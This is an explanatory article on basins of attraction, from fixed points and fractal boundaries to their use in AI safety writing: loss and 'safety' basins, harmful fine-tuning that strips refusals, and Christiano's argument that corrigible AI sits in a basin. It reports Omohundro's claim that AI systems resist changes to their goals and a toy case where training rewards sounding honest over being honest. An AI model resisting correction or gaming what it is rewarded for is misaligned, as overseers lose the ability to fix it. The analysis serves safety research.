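# Basins of attraction: the mathematics, and its use in writing about AI safety

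## Attractors, basins and the boundaries between them

An attractor is a long-run behaviour that a system settles into, and its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it. Both terms belong to dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things such as pendulums, fluids and animal populations change under a fixed rule. The usual picture is a ball in a landscape with two valleys. Friction brings the ball to rest at the bottom of one valley or the other. The two resting places are the attractors, and the basin of each is all the ground from which the ball ends up there. Writers on AI safety use both terms to discuss the training of neural networks, whether an AI that accepts correction will go on accepting it, and where long conversations between language models end up. The theory's conclusions apply to those cases only if its conditions hold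 there.

The word "attractor" is a little misleading. John Milnor (2006) cautions in *Attractor* that the term doesn't imply an attractive force and only describes where typical trajectories go. According to a footnote in the lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), some evolutionary biologists objected strongly to the word because to them it implied that some supernatural or purposeful mechanism was in charge of evolution.

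The state of a system is everything about it that one needs to know to predict what it does next, either exactly or as probabilities. The update rule describes how the state changes. It is a differential equation if time is continuous, and a function applied repeatedly (a "map") if time goes in steps. A trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from a given starting state.

### One equation, two basins

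Let the state be a single number x, and let it change according to

dx/dt = x − x³.

The right-hand side gives the velocity at each value of x. It is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so a system that starts at one of these fixed points stays there. Between 0 and 1 the velocity is positive and x rises, while above 1 it is negative and x falls. Every positive start therefore leads to 1, and by symmetry every negative start leads to −1. The attractors are 1 and −1, their basins are the positive and the negative numbers, and 0 is the boundary. Starts at 0.01 and −0.01 end two units apart, but they separate slowly at first. From 0.01, x takes about four units of time to reach 0.5.

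One can reach the same conclusion without following any trajectory. Consider the function V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, whose graph has two valleys, at −1 and 1, each a depth of 1/4 below the hump at 0. The slope of V is x³ − x, which is exactly minus the velocity. Along a trajectory, then,

dV/dt = (x³ − x)(x − x³) = −(x − x³)²,

and this is never positive. V falls all the way along, except at the fixed points, where it stands still. A function that behaves like this is a Lyapunov function, after the Russian Aleksandr Lyapunov; Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior* describes it as an energy-like function for reasoning about stability. Its attraction for engineers is that it certifies stability without any need to solve the equations. An overview by IEEE, the engineers' professional body, adds that converse theorems guarantee such a function for every asymptotically stable system (a term defined below).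 Finding it is another matter.

A Lyapunov function can also certify part of a basin. V is below zero at every starting point between 0 and √2. Since V cannot rise, trajectories from these points cannot cross the hump at V = 0, so the points all belong to the basin of 1. Points beyond √2 also belong to that basin, but this argument does not cover them. The region certified in this way is often smaller than the full basin.

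### Staying near and being drawn in

Mathematicians distinguish two properties that ordinary speech combines in the word "stable": a system stays close to a state, and it comes back to that state. A state is Lyapunov stable if every trajectory that starts close enough to it stays close forever. *Equilibrium points and Lyapunov stability* defines this more exactly: for any region around the state, however small, there is another region around it such that every trajectory starting in the second stays in the first. The trajectories don't have to approach the state. A state is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and every trajectory that starts close enough also approaches it.

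A system can stay near a state without converging to it. For a frictionless pendulum, hanging straight down is a Lyapunov stable state, because a small push causes only a small swing. But the swing never dies away, so the state is not an attractor.

Conversely, a point can attract every trajectory without being stable. Let θ be an angle on a circle, with dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ. The velocity is zero at θ = 0 and positive everywhere else, so every trajectory moves round in the same direction and approaches 0. A trajectory that starts at 0.01 radians, just past 0, has to go round almost the whole circle to get there, and after 200 units of time it is at the point opposite 0. So 0 is not stable, because some trajectories that start arbitrarily close to it travel far away before returning. Milnor's *On the Concept of Attractor* (1985) uses the discrete-time version of this example, θ → θ + 1 − cos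 θ.

Whether 0 counts as an attractor depends on the definition, and Milnor found no agreement on the most useful one. By his account, writers of the 1950s applied the word to single points, and Auslander, Bhatia and Seibert extended it in 1964 to larger sets, including unstable ones, but most later authors required some form of stability. *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics* (Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán, 2009) gives a typical strict definition, in which trajectories that start in the set remain in it, the set attracts everything in some open region around it, it is Lyapunov stable, and no smaller set meets these conditions. Milnor's own definition omits stability and requires only that a randomly chosen starting point have a positive chance of ending up at the set, and that every part of the set play an essential role. The point 0 on the circle meets this definition. *Small Random Perturbations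 of Dynamical Systems and the Definition of Attractors* (Ruelle, 1981) proposes a definition based on what survives small random disturbances, because the attractors that people see in computer plots and experiments need not attract a whole open region.

For most purposes, the strict definition of an attractor is the useful one. It is a set of states that trajectories starting nearby approach and then do not leave, and it contains no smaller set with the same properties. In the equation dx/dt = x − x³, every trajectory approaches or enters the interval from −1 to 1, and none leaves it. Without the condition about smaller sets, the whole interval would count as an attractor, which would hide the fact that trajectories starting below 0 approach −1 and those starting above 0 approach 1.

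### Boundaries without attractors

The frictionless pendulum's energy never changes. With little energy it swings back and forth, and with enough it goes over the top and keeps rotating. If all its states are plotted in a plane, with angle on one axis and speed on the other, a single curve divides the swinging states from the rotating ones. This curve is a separatrix, a boundary between regions of starting states that lead to different long-run behaviour. The point 0 in the first example is also a separatrix, but the pendulum has no attractor on either side of its curve, so a sharp divide between two kinds of outcome is not evidence of basins.

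Hamiltonian systems, roughly those without friction, have no attractors. Aguirre and his co-authors point out that these systems preserve volume. A blob of starting states may stretch and fold over time, but it never shrinks, so it cannot collapse onto a point. Such a system can at most have "exit basins", sets of starting states that leave a region by the same way out, as stars may leave a galaxy. Attractors need dissipation, and with any friction at all, the hanging pendulum becomes asymptotically stable.

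An example from Sommerer's *The End of Classical Determinism* (1995) shows how friction affects the boundary. A particle with some inertia rolls in a double valley with weak friction. If it starts at rest a little to the right of the central hump, it settles on the right. If it starts higher up the right-hand slope, it has enough energy to cross the hump once and settles on the left. From higher still, it crosses twice and ends on the right again. The outcome therefore alternates as the starting position moves up the slope. In the full plane of positions and speeds, each basin is a curved band, and the boundary between them consists of the starts from which the particle comes to rest exactly on top of the hump. These are so rare that an experiment would almost never hit one.

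### Fixed points, cycles and strange attractors

An attractor need not be a point. The next simplest kind is a limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby trajectories approach and then go round for ever. Milnor's example in *Attractor* is a flow in the plane which, written in terms of the distance r from the centre and the angle φ, comes to

dr/dt = r − r³, dφ/dt = 2.

The distance obeys the equation of the first example, so it tends to 1 from every start except the centre, while the angle changes at a steady rate. The attractor is the circle of radius one. The state never comes to rest, but its motion approaches a regular cycle around this circle.

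Strange attractors are less orderly. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations, a drastic simplification of the motion of a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Almost every trajectory of the Lorenz system approaches the same bounded set, shaped somewhat like a pair of wings, and circles one wing and then the other in an order that never repeats. Two states on this set that start very close together separate exponentially fast. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which nearby trajectories move apart (if positive) or together (if negative). The largest one for the Lorenz system is about 0.9, so a small error grows tenfold roughly every two and a half units of time. If we know which basin a system started in, we can predict which attractor it will approach, but on a strange attractor like this one we can't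 predict its position for long.

### When the boundary is fractal

The boundaries so far have been points and smooth curves. Many are neither, and a familiar piece of school mathematics is enough to produce one. Newton's method finds a root of an equation by repeated correction of a guess. For z³ = 1, with z a complex number (a point in the plane), the rule is

z → (2z³ + 1) / (3z²).

The three roots, 1 and two others, are attractors spaced evenly around the circle of radius one. If every starting point went to the nearest root, the basins would be three equal wedges of the plane. Aguirre and colleagues report that Arthur Cayley was working on the basins of this problem in 1879, and that it was solved only a century later, with computers.

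The formula divides by zero at z = 0. Any start on the straight line from 0 through a root, however close to 0, goes to that root, so all three basins meet at 0. Three starting points land on 0 at the next step, one of them at about −0.794. The rule maps a tiny patch around each of these points onto a patch around 0, so all three basins meet there as well. Each of these points has three predecessors, and each of those has three more. There are therefore infinitely many points where all three basins meet, at every scale, and no stretch of boundary separates only two.

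This is a fractal basin boundary, which stays intricate at every magnification, so small errors in the starting point leave the outcome uncertain. The same effect occurs with real numbers. Newton's method for x³ − 2x² − 11x + 12 = 0, whose roots are 4, 1 and −3, converges to −3 from a starting value of 2.352836327 and to 1 from 2.352836323.

Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) put a number on this kind of uncertainty and related it to the fractal dimension of the boundary. The procedure is simple enough. Choose many starts at random, give each a partner at distance ε, run both, and count the share f(ε) of pairs whose members go to different attractors. Then repeat with a smaller ε. Typically the share follows a power law,

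f(ε) ∝ ε^α,

where α is the uncertainty exponent. A smooth boundary has α = 1: halve the error about the start and the share of uncertain starts halves too. With α = 0.2, halving that share takes 2⁵ = 32 times the precision, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100,000 times. The exponent equals the dimension of the space of states minus the dimension of the boundary, so in a plane α = 0.2 means a boundary of dimension 1.8, nearly thick enough to fill an area. The extreme case is the riddled basin, in which every point has pieces of another attractor's basin arbitrarily close by. Such a basin contains no safe interior at all, although the update rule is completely deterministic.

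A boundary can also turn from smooth to fractal as conditions change. In *Emergence of chaos and fractality in the basin boundary*, Wang, Ayats and colleagues (2026) simulated a fluid between two rotating cylinders, where smooth flow and a more complicated flow are both attractors. As the inner cylinder turned faster, the boundary between their basins merged with a chaotic saddle, a set near which trajectories move erratically for a time before leaving. This gave the boundary the saddle's fractal structure.

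### Noise turns basins into waiting rooms

All this assumes that nothing disturbs the system. Suppose that random kicks act on x in the first example, and that over one unit of time they add up to a typical displacement of σ. Near 1, the drift nearly always brings the state back towards 1. Very rarely, though, a run of kicks in the same direction carries it past the boundary at 0, and it then drifts to −1.

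The average wait follows from a formula known as Kramers' law, which Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews. The wait grows exponentially with the height of the hump above the valley floor, divided by σ²/2, and the curvatures of valley and hump supply a factor in front. Here the height is 1/4 and the factor about 4.4, which gives

average escape time ≈ 4.4 × exp(0.5/σ²).

For σ = 0.25, the exponent is 8 and the wait is about 13,000 units of time. Halving the noise to 0.125 raises the exponent to 32 and the wait to some 350 trillion units. These approximations improve as the noise gets weaker, but the pattern is robust. A modest change in the noise determines whether anyone can expect to see an escape. The width of the basin has little effect on the wait. The basin of 1 stretches to infinity, but a hump of height 1/4 is all that holds the state there.

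A region is metastable if a noisy system stays in it for a long time but eventually leaves. Strictly speaking, the noisy version of x − x³ no longer has separate basins, because every trajectory eventually visits both valleys and in the long run spends half its time in each, wherever it started. If one valley were deeper and the noise were weak, the system would in the long run spend nearly all its time in the deeper valley, even if it started in the other.

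When noise is weak, escape times follow an exponential distribution, so the time a system has already spent in a valley doesn't affect how much longer it can be expected to stay. Berglund's sketch of the proof treats the process as a series of independent attempts to escape, each with the same tiny chance of success. The exponential law also holds for systems whose motion is not simply downhill. For these, the quasipotential, which is the least forcing needed to push the system against the drift to the edge of the basin, replaces the height of the hump. *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process* (2025) extends the sharper formula, which includes the factor in front, to particles with inertia.

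A system can leave a long-lasting state even without noise. Turbulence in a pipe at moderate flow speeds looks like an attractor, but Wang and colleagues cite experiments and simulations in which it always died out eventually, sometimes after an extremely long time. In these too, the chance of it dying out did not depend on how long it had already lasted. Wang and colleagues call such a state a pseudo-attractor. Observing it for a limited time is not enough by itself to distinguish it from a true attractor.

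### What a claim about basins requires

To say that a system has a basin of attraction, in the mathematical sense, is to say that five things hold.

1. There is a complete state. For Sommerer's particle, position alone will not do: the same position with a different speed can lead to the other valley. Anything that affects the next step and is missing from the description can make a basin appear where there is none, or blur one that exists.

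2. The update rule does not change. Subtract a constant c from the first equation, so that dx/dt = x − x³ − c. At c = 0.3 the boundary has moved from 0 to about 0.34, and a state at 0.2 that was on its way to 1 now goes to the negative side. Above c = 0.385 the positive attractor no longer exists. Small changes do less harm: by a theorem in *Attraction and Repulsion*, a slight alteration of the rule can neither abolish a compact attracting set nor make it much larger, though it can make it much smaller. And if the rule varies on a known schedule, one can count the time as part of the state, which gives a fixed rule again.

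3. There is a measure of distance between states, since "approach" means that a distance shrinks to zero. The choice matters. Under the rule x → x + 1 a number grows without limit and approaches nothing. But bend the line into a circle, with one extra point "at infinity" to close it, and, as Milnor notes, that point attracts every trajectory.

4. There is a set of states that trajectories approach and then do not leave. In a noisy system this can hold only for a stated length of time, and the claim is then about a metastable region.

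5. Some starts outside the set lead to it. If a point goes round a circle in steps that never bring it back exactly to where it began, the whole circle counts as an attractor under Milnor's definition, and it attracts nothing beyond itself. A set so large that it takes in every possible state meets the fourth condition trivially, and there is nowhere left for a trajectory to come from.

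## Basins in training and in a model's internal computation

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a neural network that stores memories as attractors. It has N units, each with the value +1 or −1, and a connection weight for every pair of units. The units update one at a time. Each unit multiplies the values of the others by the connection weights, adds up the results, and takes the sign of the total as its new value. To store a pattern p, one sets the weight between units i and j to pᵢpⱼ. For several patterns, the weight is the sum of these products.

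With one stored pattern, p, the basin is easy to work out. Let m be the number of units that agree with p minus the number that disagree. The total at unit i is pᵢ(m − 1) if the unit agrees and pᵢ(m + 1) if it doesn't. If 60 of 100 units agree, m is 20 and both totals have the sign of pᵢ, so each update either keeps a correct value or corrects a wrong one. Every start with more than half of the units correct therefore leads to p, and every start with fewer than half leads to the reverse pattern, −p, even though only p was stored. Hopfield also defined an energy that no update can raise, which serves as a Lyapunov function. These are basins of attraction in the full mathematical sense. The state is the list of N values, the connection weights stay fixed, and the distance between two states is the number of units that differ.

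In today's networks, researchers can look for attractors in the weights, which change during training, and in the activations, which change while the network runs. Activations are the numbers a network computes on its way from input to output.

### The step size decides which minima attract

Training adjusts the weights w to reduce a loss L, a number that measures the network's error on its training data. The basic method is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step downhill:

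w → w − η∇L(w).

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss and η is the step size, or learning rate. For a single weight with L = 2w², the slope is 4w, so each step multiplies w by 1 − 4η. At η = 0.4 the factor is −0.6, and w goes from 1 to −0.6, 0.36 and −0.22, approaching the minimum at 0. At η = 0.6 the factor is −1.4, and w goes from 1 to −1.4, 1.96 and −2.74. The minimum attracts when η is below 0.5 and repels when η is above it. At η = 0.5, w alternates between 1 and −1 forever, so the minimum is Lyapunov stable but attracts nothing. The loss surface is the same in all these cases, so the basins depend on the step size as well as the surface.

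With many weights, the stability of a minimum depends on its sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction. A minimum repels almost every nearby start if its sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) studies losses such as L = ½(uv − 1)², whose minima form the curve uv = 1. The sharpness at each minimum is u² + v². With η = 0.5 the limit is 4, so the minimum at (1, 1) is stable and the one at (3, 1/3) is not, although the loss is zero at both. Liang and Montúfar proved that any patch around a point on the edge of the region from which training converges, however small, contains starts that end at widely separated minima. When they added a penalty on large weights, a common practice, the edge itself became fractal.

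An earlier and better-known fractal is the boundary between training settings that lead to convergence and those that don't. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, repeatedly trained a network of 272 weights from the same start, with different step sizes for its two layers, and mapped which pairs of step sizes led to convergence. The boundary stayed intricate even when magnified more than ten billion times. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), a follow-up on transformers (the design behind current language models), gives the fractal dimensions he reported as 1.17 to 1.98. According to *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024), a very simple departure from a bowl-shaped loss is enough to produce such boundaries. But each point on these maps stands for a different update rule, so the maps do not show basins.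 One of Sohl-Dickstein's six experiments comes closest to showing them, because one of its axes was the average value of the starting weights.

### What is proved, and which conditions real training breaks

The main general theorem concerns saddle points, places where the loss is level but curves downwards in at least one direction (a "strict" saddle) and may curve upwards in others. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, give the example

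f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2,

which is the double valley from the first section with a second direction added. Starts with y exactly 0 slide to the saddle at (0, 0). Any other start ends at one of the minima, (0, 1) or (0, −1), unless it is so far out that the steps overshoot. The starts with y = 0 form a line, and a random point in the plane has zero chance of landing on a given line.

Lee and colleagues proved that the same holds in general. If the step size is below 1 divided by the greatest curvature of the loss, a random start has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle. Close to the saddle, the starts that converge to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. Small steps make the update reversible, so tracing that surface back through any number of steps yields only more such surfaces. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends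 the proof to several related methods. The theorem does not limit how long a run takes to leave the saddle. With steps of 0.1, a start at y = 0.000001 needs about 140 steps to reach y = 0.5. The theorem also does not identify the minimum at which a run will end.

Real training breaks the condition on step size. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues trained an image classifier with η = 0.01, for which the limit on sharpness is 200. The sharpness reached that limit at around step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate, the oscillations grew and the loss rose, as in the example with η = 0.6. But instead of diverging, the run moved to a region of lower sharpness and the oscillations shrank. This pattern recurred for the rest of training, because large oscillations in the sharpest direction push the weights towards flatter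 regions. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues describe the averaged path with a differential equation, the central flow, which *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives as a formal limit of gradient descent. A smoother system may therefore underlie the oscillating path of the weights.

Those runs used the whole training set at every step. Ordinary training uses a small random batch, so the update rule is random and a basin can at best be metastable. Developers also change the step size on a schedule, and popular methods such as Adam keep running averages of past slopes, so the weights alone are not the complete state. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. The average update may still depend only on the weights, but it need not point downhill on any fixed loss. If it doesn't, the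 loss no longer works as a Lyapunov function, and the weights could in principle cycle.

Training may have no resting point. A standard loss for classifying a single example is L = ln(1 + e^(−w)), which keeps falling as w grows, so training increases w without limit. Large networks also have connected sets of minima, in which no single point is an attractor because its neighbours are at rest too. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, found that when the loss levels off, the weights may still be travelling a long way through flat regions. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) reports that runs from slightly different starts drift apart inside regions of low loss. Developers stop training when the budget runs out or the results are good enough, and the weights may still be moving at that point.

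### Low loss, safe behaviour and intended values

Machine learning researchers often use "basin" to mean a loss basin, a connected region of weights where the loss is low. Such a region need not attract anything. For L = 2w², the loss is below 0.02 wherever w lies between −0.1 and 0.1. With a learning rate of η = 0.6, gradient descent leaves that interval from every starting point in it except 0.

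The usual test for whether two trained networks share a loss basin is to blend their weights in varying proportions and measure the loss of each blend. The "loss barrier" is the highest loss among the blends minus the average loss of the two networks. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) usually leaves a model in its original loss basin. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) tested a form of fine-tuning that makes only restricted changes to the weights. The barrier between models grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the reference duration.

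Networks trained separately usually have a high barrier between them, partly because one can reorder a network's internal units without changing what it computes. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, searched for reorderings, rotations and other transformations that align two networks without changing what either computes. After alignment, the barrier nearly vanished for language models with 160 million weights and was small for models with billions. This result concerns geometry rather than training dynamics, since the two training runs had ended far apart and neither would have moved on to the other's endpoint.

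The "safety basin" comes from an experiment on finished models. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, took four open models of 7 or 8 billion weights whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. They changed the weights in random directions by increasing amounts and counted how often each altered model failed to refuse 80 harmful prompts. The models refused about as reliably as before until the changes reached a certain size, beyond which refusals dropped abruptly. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the safety basin as the set of bounded changes that keep a harmfulness score below a threshold, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) likewise describes a flat interior with a sharp edge. The definition involves no update rule, so a model moved a little way from its original weights stays where it is.

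The effect of fine-tuning depends on the training data. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models, Llama 2, on just 10 harmful examples, and its failure rate on 520 prompts rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. With 100 harmful examples, the rate reached 95.4%. When they mixed 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones, it stayed at 0.2%.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found similar plateaus for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, whereas Peng and colleagues had seen capabilities decline gradually. The plateaus grew with model size. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left safety intact at a given size of change. In the worst direction, a very small change made performance collapse, and harmful fine-tuning moved the weights in nearly that direction. The plateaus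 appear mainly when researchers score each answer as right or wrong. The landscape is smooth if they instead measure the probabilities that the model assigns to answers. Chen and colleagues argue that the scoring does not fully explain the plateaus, because inside them the wording of an answer often changes while its conclusion stays correct.

Harmless training data can also take a model out of the safe region. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how this happens, which can be illustrated with two weights. Suppose the new task uses weight a, safety depends on weight b, and the loss on the new task is −a − γab. Both weights start at 0, where the slope in the direction of b is zero, so training appears not to affect safety. But a grows roughly as the training time t, which creates a slope of −γa in the direction of b, and b grows as γt²/2.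 If the damage to safety is λb²/2, it equals λγ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

Springer and colleagues proved that early in training the damage grows at least this fast if safety depends on a few sharply curved directions and the new task's curvature pushes the weights along them. The main proof assumes that the model starts out perfectly aligned, though they say weaker assumptions suffice. Under these conditions, gradient descent on the new task moves the weights out of the safe region at an increasing rate.

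Even where training has an attractor, the attractor is a set of weights with low loss, and those weights need not match the values the developers intended. Suppose a model rates answers by a × (is honest) + b × (sounds honest), and the two always coincide in the training data. The loss then depends only on a + b, say L = (a + b − 1)², and every point on the line a + b = 1 has zero loss. Gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts, so a − b stays fixed. Training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and training that starts at (0, 0.8) ends at (0.1, 0.9), where the model mostly rewards answers for sounding honest. With a step size below 0.5, the line attracts the whole plane, but the intended point, (1, 0), attracts only starting points where a exceeds b by exactly 1. The argument that correctable AI systems sit in a basin of attraction therefore needs more support than the fact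 that training lowers the loss.

### Models that reason in loops

Some recent models solve puzzles by repeatedly applying the same layers to a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. After each loop, one can decode a candidate answer from that state. With the weights and the puzzle fixed, each hidden state fully determines the next by the same rule. The physicist William Gilpin's group at the University of Texas at Austin studied such models in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026). They used four models on four kinds of task: Equilibrium Reasoners on Sudoku, Fixed-Point Reasoning Models on mazes, the Tiny Recursive Model on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and the looped language model Parcae on Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

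For each puzzle, the researchers varied only the starting hidden state, which in the Sudoku model consists of 97 × 512 numbers (about 50,000). They took random two-dimensional slices through the space of starting states, ran the model from a 200 × 200 grid of points in each slice, and counted the loops until the decoded answer stopped changing. On hard puzzles, the map of these counts was fractal, and a tiny change in the starting state could increase the count by orders of magnitude.

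To compare puzzles, the researchers divided each slice into small boxes and computed −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ in each box, where pᵢ is the share of starts with a particular settling time. This value is 0 if every start in the box takes equally long to settle, and about 0.69 if the starts are split evenly between two settling times. The average over all boxes is the basin entropy. Across at least 300 slices for each pairing of model and task, basin entropy rose strongly with the average number of loops, which they treat as a measure of difficulty. The uncertainty exponent, applied to settling times, gave similar results. In some models, however, the maps became less intricate at higher magnification, so those maps are not true fractals.

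These "basins" are regions of similar settling time. Lai and colleagues left out slices in which fewer than 90% of the starts reached the model's final solution, so nearly all the starts they analysed belong to the basin of a single attractor, in the sense of the first section. The fractal pattern is in how long the starts take to reach that attractor.

The delays arise near saddle points. As in the example from Lee and colleagues, a state that comes close to a saddle lingers there, and tiny differences determine how long it stays and which way it leaves. When the team decoded the hidden states of slow runs near saddles, they found nearly correct answers, either Sudoku grids with a repeated digit or maze routes that ran into a dead end. Neighbouring runs also separated further on puzzles where the model switched more often between candidate answers.

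In another experiment the group followed this structure as it formed, by training a small looped model to solve eight equations in eight unknowns. Each unknown could be 0, 1 or 2, which gave 6,561 candidate answers. Early in training the model had several true basins, most of them around wrong answers, and the settling times showed no fractal pattern. After about 150,000 training steps the wrong answers lost their stability and became saddles. The model started to solve the problems, and the fractal delays appeared at the same time. Small differences grew only in the unknowns that take several steps of elimination to find.

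Ordinary chatbots instead pass the text through a stack of layers once for each new token (a word or part of one), and each layer typically has its own weights. The prompt fixes the starting activations, the choice of token is usually random, and the model doesn't keep running until a hidden state settles. Lai and colleagues suggest that written chains of reasoning are trajectories too, but they experimented only on looped models. The one most like a chatbot was Parcae, a model with 140 million weights that they had fine-tuned on Countdown with smaller steps per loop than in the original. They call slowdowns an inevitable consequence of hard problems in modern AI models, but for chatbots this is still a conjecture.

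### Claims about ordinary language models

Two papers from 2026 claim to find attractors inside ordinary language models. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sets of prompts, each on one subject. Questions about *The Lord of the Rings* that share almost no words produce similar activations by layer 24. Programming languages cluster at layer 19 and works of literature at layer 18. Chytas and Singh interpret the layers as repeated contractions (maps that shrink distances) that bring the activations towards a "concept attractor". They estimate this attractor by averaging the activations.

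Chytas and Singh used the clusters in a test where a model must withhold what it knows about certain fictional authors. They blocked any answer whose activations resembled the average activations for one of those authors. On the hardest version of the test, the overlap between the model's answers and the forbidden material fell from 97.7 to 19.5, while a score for general usefulness fell only from 62.7 to 61.3.

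But the model does not apply a single unchanging rule. Its 32 layers have different weights, and each acts once per token. Counting the layer number as part of the state would give a single rule, but the process would still end after 32 steps and have no long-run behaviour. Chytas and Singh get a repeated rule by fitting, for each concept, a single contraction that approximates the layers' effect when applied several times. Such a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeating it moves every starting point towards that fixed point. The map for Tolkien would therefore move even a question about Python towards Tolkien. The basins are separate because Chytas and Singh chose a different map for each concept.

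Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, has a better candidate for an update rule, which is the production of one token, including the random choice of which token. The model's weights are the same at every step, so the rule involves chance but doesn't change. Akarlar sampled 20 completions of each of 61 prompts from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two false answers. For example, it sometimes correctly named the capital of Myanmar as Naypyidaw and sometimes named it as Yangon. Akarlar then copied activations between runs on eight of these prompts. At the most effective layer, an activation from a false run turned a correct run false in 87.5% of trials, while the reverse corrected a false run in at most 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that false answers occupy a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

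This evidence is weak. Each percentage comes from 24 trials and is the best result from 28 layers, and Akarlar acknowledges not correcting for picking the best. Akarlar also compares both percentages with 10.4%, the rate of *correct* answers when the model tries again. The 87.5% should be compared with the rate of *false* answers on a new try, which could be anything up to about 90%. If that rate is high, a disturbed run may give a false answer simply because most runs on these prompts do.

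The activation at one layer is not a complete state either, because the next token depends on all the text so far. Once a run has produced "Yangon", that word stays in the text after the researcher replaces the activation, and it may be enough to keep the answer false. A complete state has to include the text, which grows by one token at every step, so anyone claiming that two runs approach the same attractor would first have to define a distance between texts of different lengths.

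## The claim that correctable AI systems sit in a basin of attraction

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts and helps with its overseers' efforts to correct it. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano claimed that this property "marks out a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes". If he is right, developers don't have to give an AI exactly the right values, because an AI that starts close enough will help them correct the remaining errors.

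### How the words entered alignment writing

Christiano was answering an older, more pessimistic argument. He quotes Steve Omohundro's claim in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all systems will protect their utility functions (formal descriptions of their goals) from modification. If so, an AI with slightly wrong goals would keep them and build them into any successor it designed.

Christiano credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with introducing the idea of corrigibility to AI, and Robert Miles with naming it. A later critique, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), describes a corrigible AI in Yudkowsky's sense as one that "somehow understands that it may be flawed". Engineers would have to get this one property right in advance, and could then fix everything else by trial and error. Yudkowsky's version does not include a basin around corrigibility itself, an idea the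 critique traces to Christiano.

In 2022 Wei Dai asked whether human values have a similar basin. In 2024 Max Harms used the idea in CAST (Corrigibility as Singular Target), a proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. Harms expects an almost-corrigible AI to help its creators modify it, and so to become truly corrigible over time. In 2025 Anthropic used the phrase "attractor state" for something else, the way some conversations between models end.

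### Christiano's argument step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. The AI knows roughly what its overseer wants.
2. The overseer wants the AI's errors fixed.
3. The AI therefore helps to fix them.
4. Fixes remove error faster than new error arrives.

Christiano defended the first step with simple cases. He argued that an AI doesn't need an accurate model of human preferences to predict that someone who presses its off button wants it to turn off, or that people dislike being lied to. Yudkowsky had suggested that such judgments seem easy only to humans. Christiano replied that recognising whether a given plan would mislead someone is objectively easier than inventing the deception, and that smarter systems will be better at it. He added that this mostly applies to situations like those in training.

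The next two steps depend on why the AI cooperates. Most agents would want their successors to share their own preferences, including any distortions, but a corrigible agent wants its successors to share the overseer's. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it knows the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Christiano contrasts this with an AI that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with the overseer. If their goals differ even slightly, the two become adversaries. He proposes an AI that acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, which include a preference for being able to correct it.

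A commenter on the post reaches a similar conclusion from probability theory. The commenter argues that an AI that treats human preferences as unknown has a reason to gather more evidence about them, and to be pessimistic about any outcome whose value it is unsure of.

Christiano does not defend the fourth step. He writes that unless drift is large enough to disrupt corrigibility, the AI will "continue to attempt to correct and manage that drift", but an attempt can fail or be too slow. He also calls the argument a simplification and "not at all formal", and accepts that some small changes to a mind would end its corrigibility. He hopes developers can design systems for which such changes are unlikely.

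People often conflate the claim that a corrigible AI will stay corrigible with the claim that a partly corrigible AI will become more so. In mathematical terms, the first claim is that corrigibility is asymptotically stable, and the second is that its basin is wide. An attractor can have a very narrow basin, so evidence for the first claim does not establish the second.

### A toy model of error and correction

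The following model is only an illustration, and Christiano does not use it. Let e be the AI's total error. Each round of development adds an amount d. Correction removes a share c of the existing error, but only while e is below a limit E, beyond which the AI no longer cooperates:

e → (1 − c)e + d if e is below E,
e → e + d otherwise.

Suppose d = 0.02 and c = 0.2. The error stops changing when a round removes as much as it adds, which happens at e = 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. If E is 0.5, every error that starts below 0.5 settles at 0.1, and its distance from 0.1 shrinks by a fifth each round. If E is 0.05, no starting error settles at 0.1. Even an AI that starts with no error goes to 0.02, 0.036, 0.049 and 0.059, and after that its error grows by 0.02 a round without limit.

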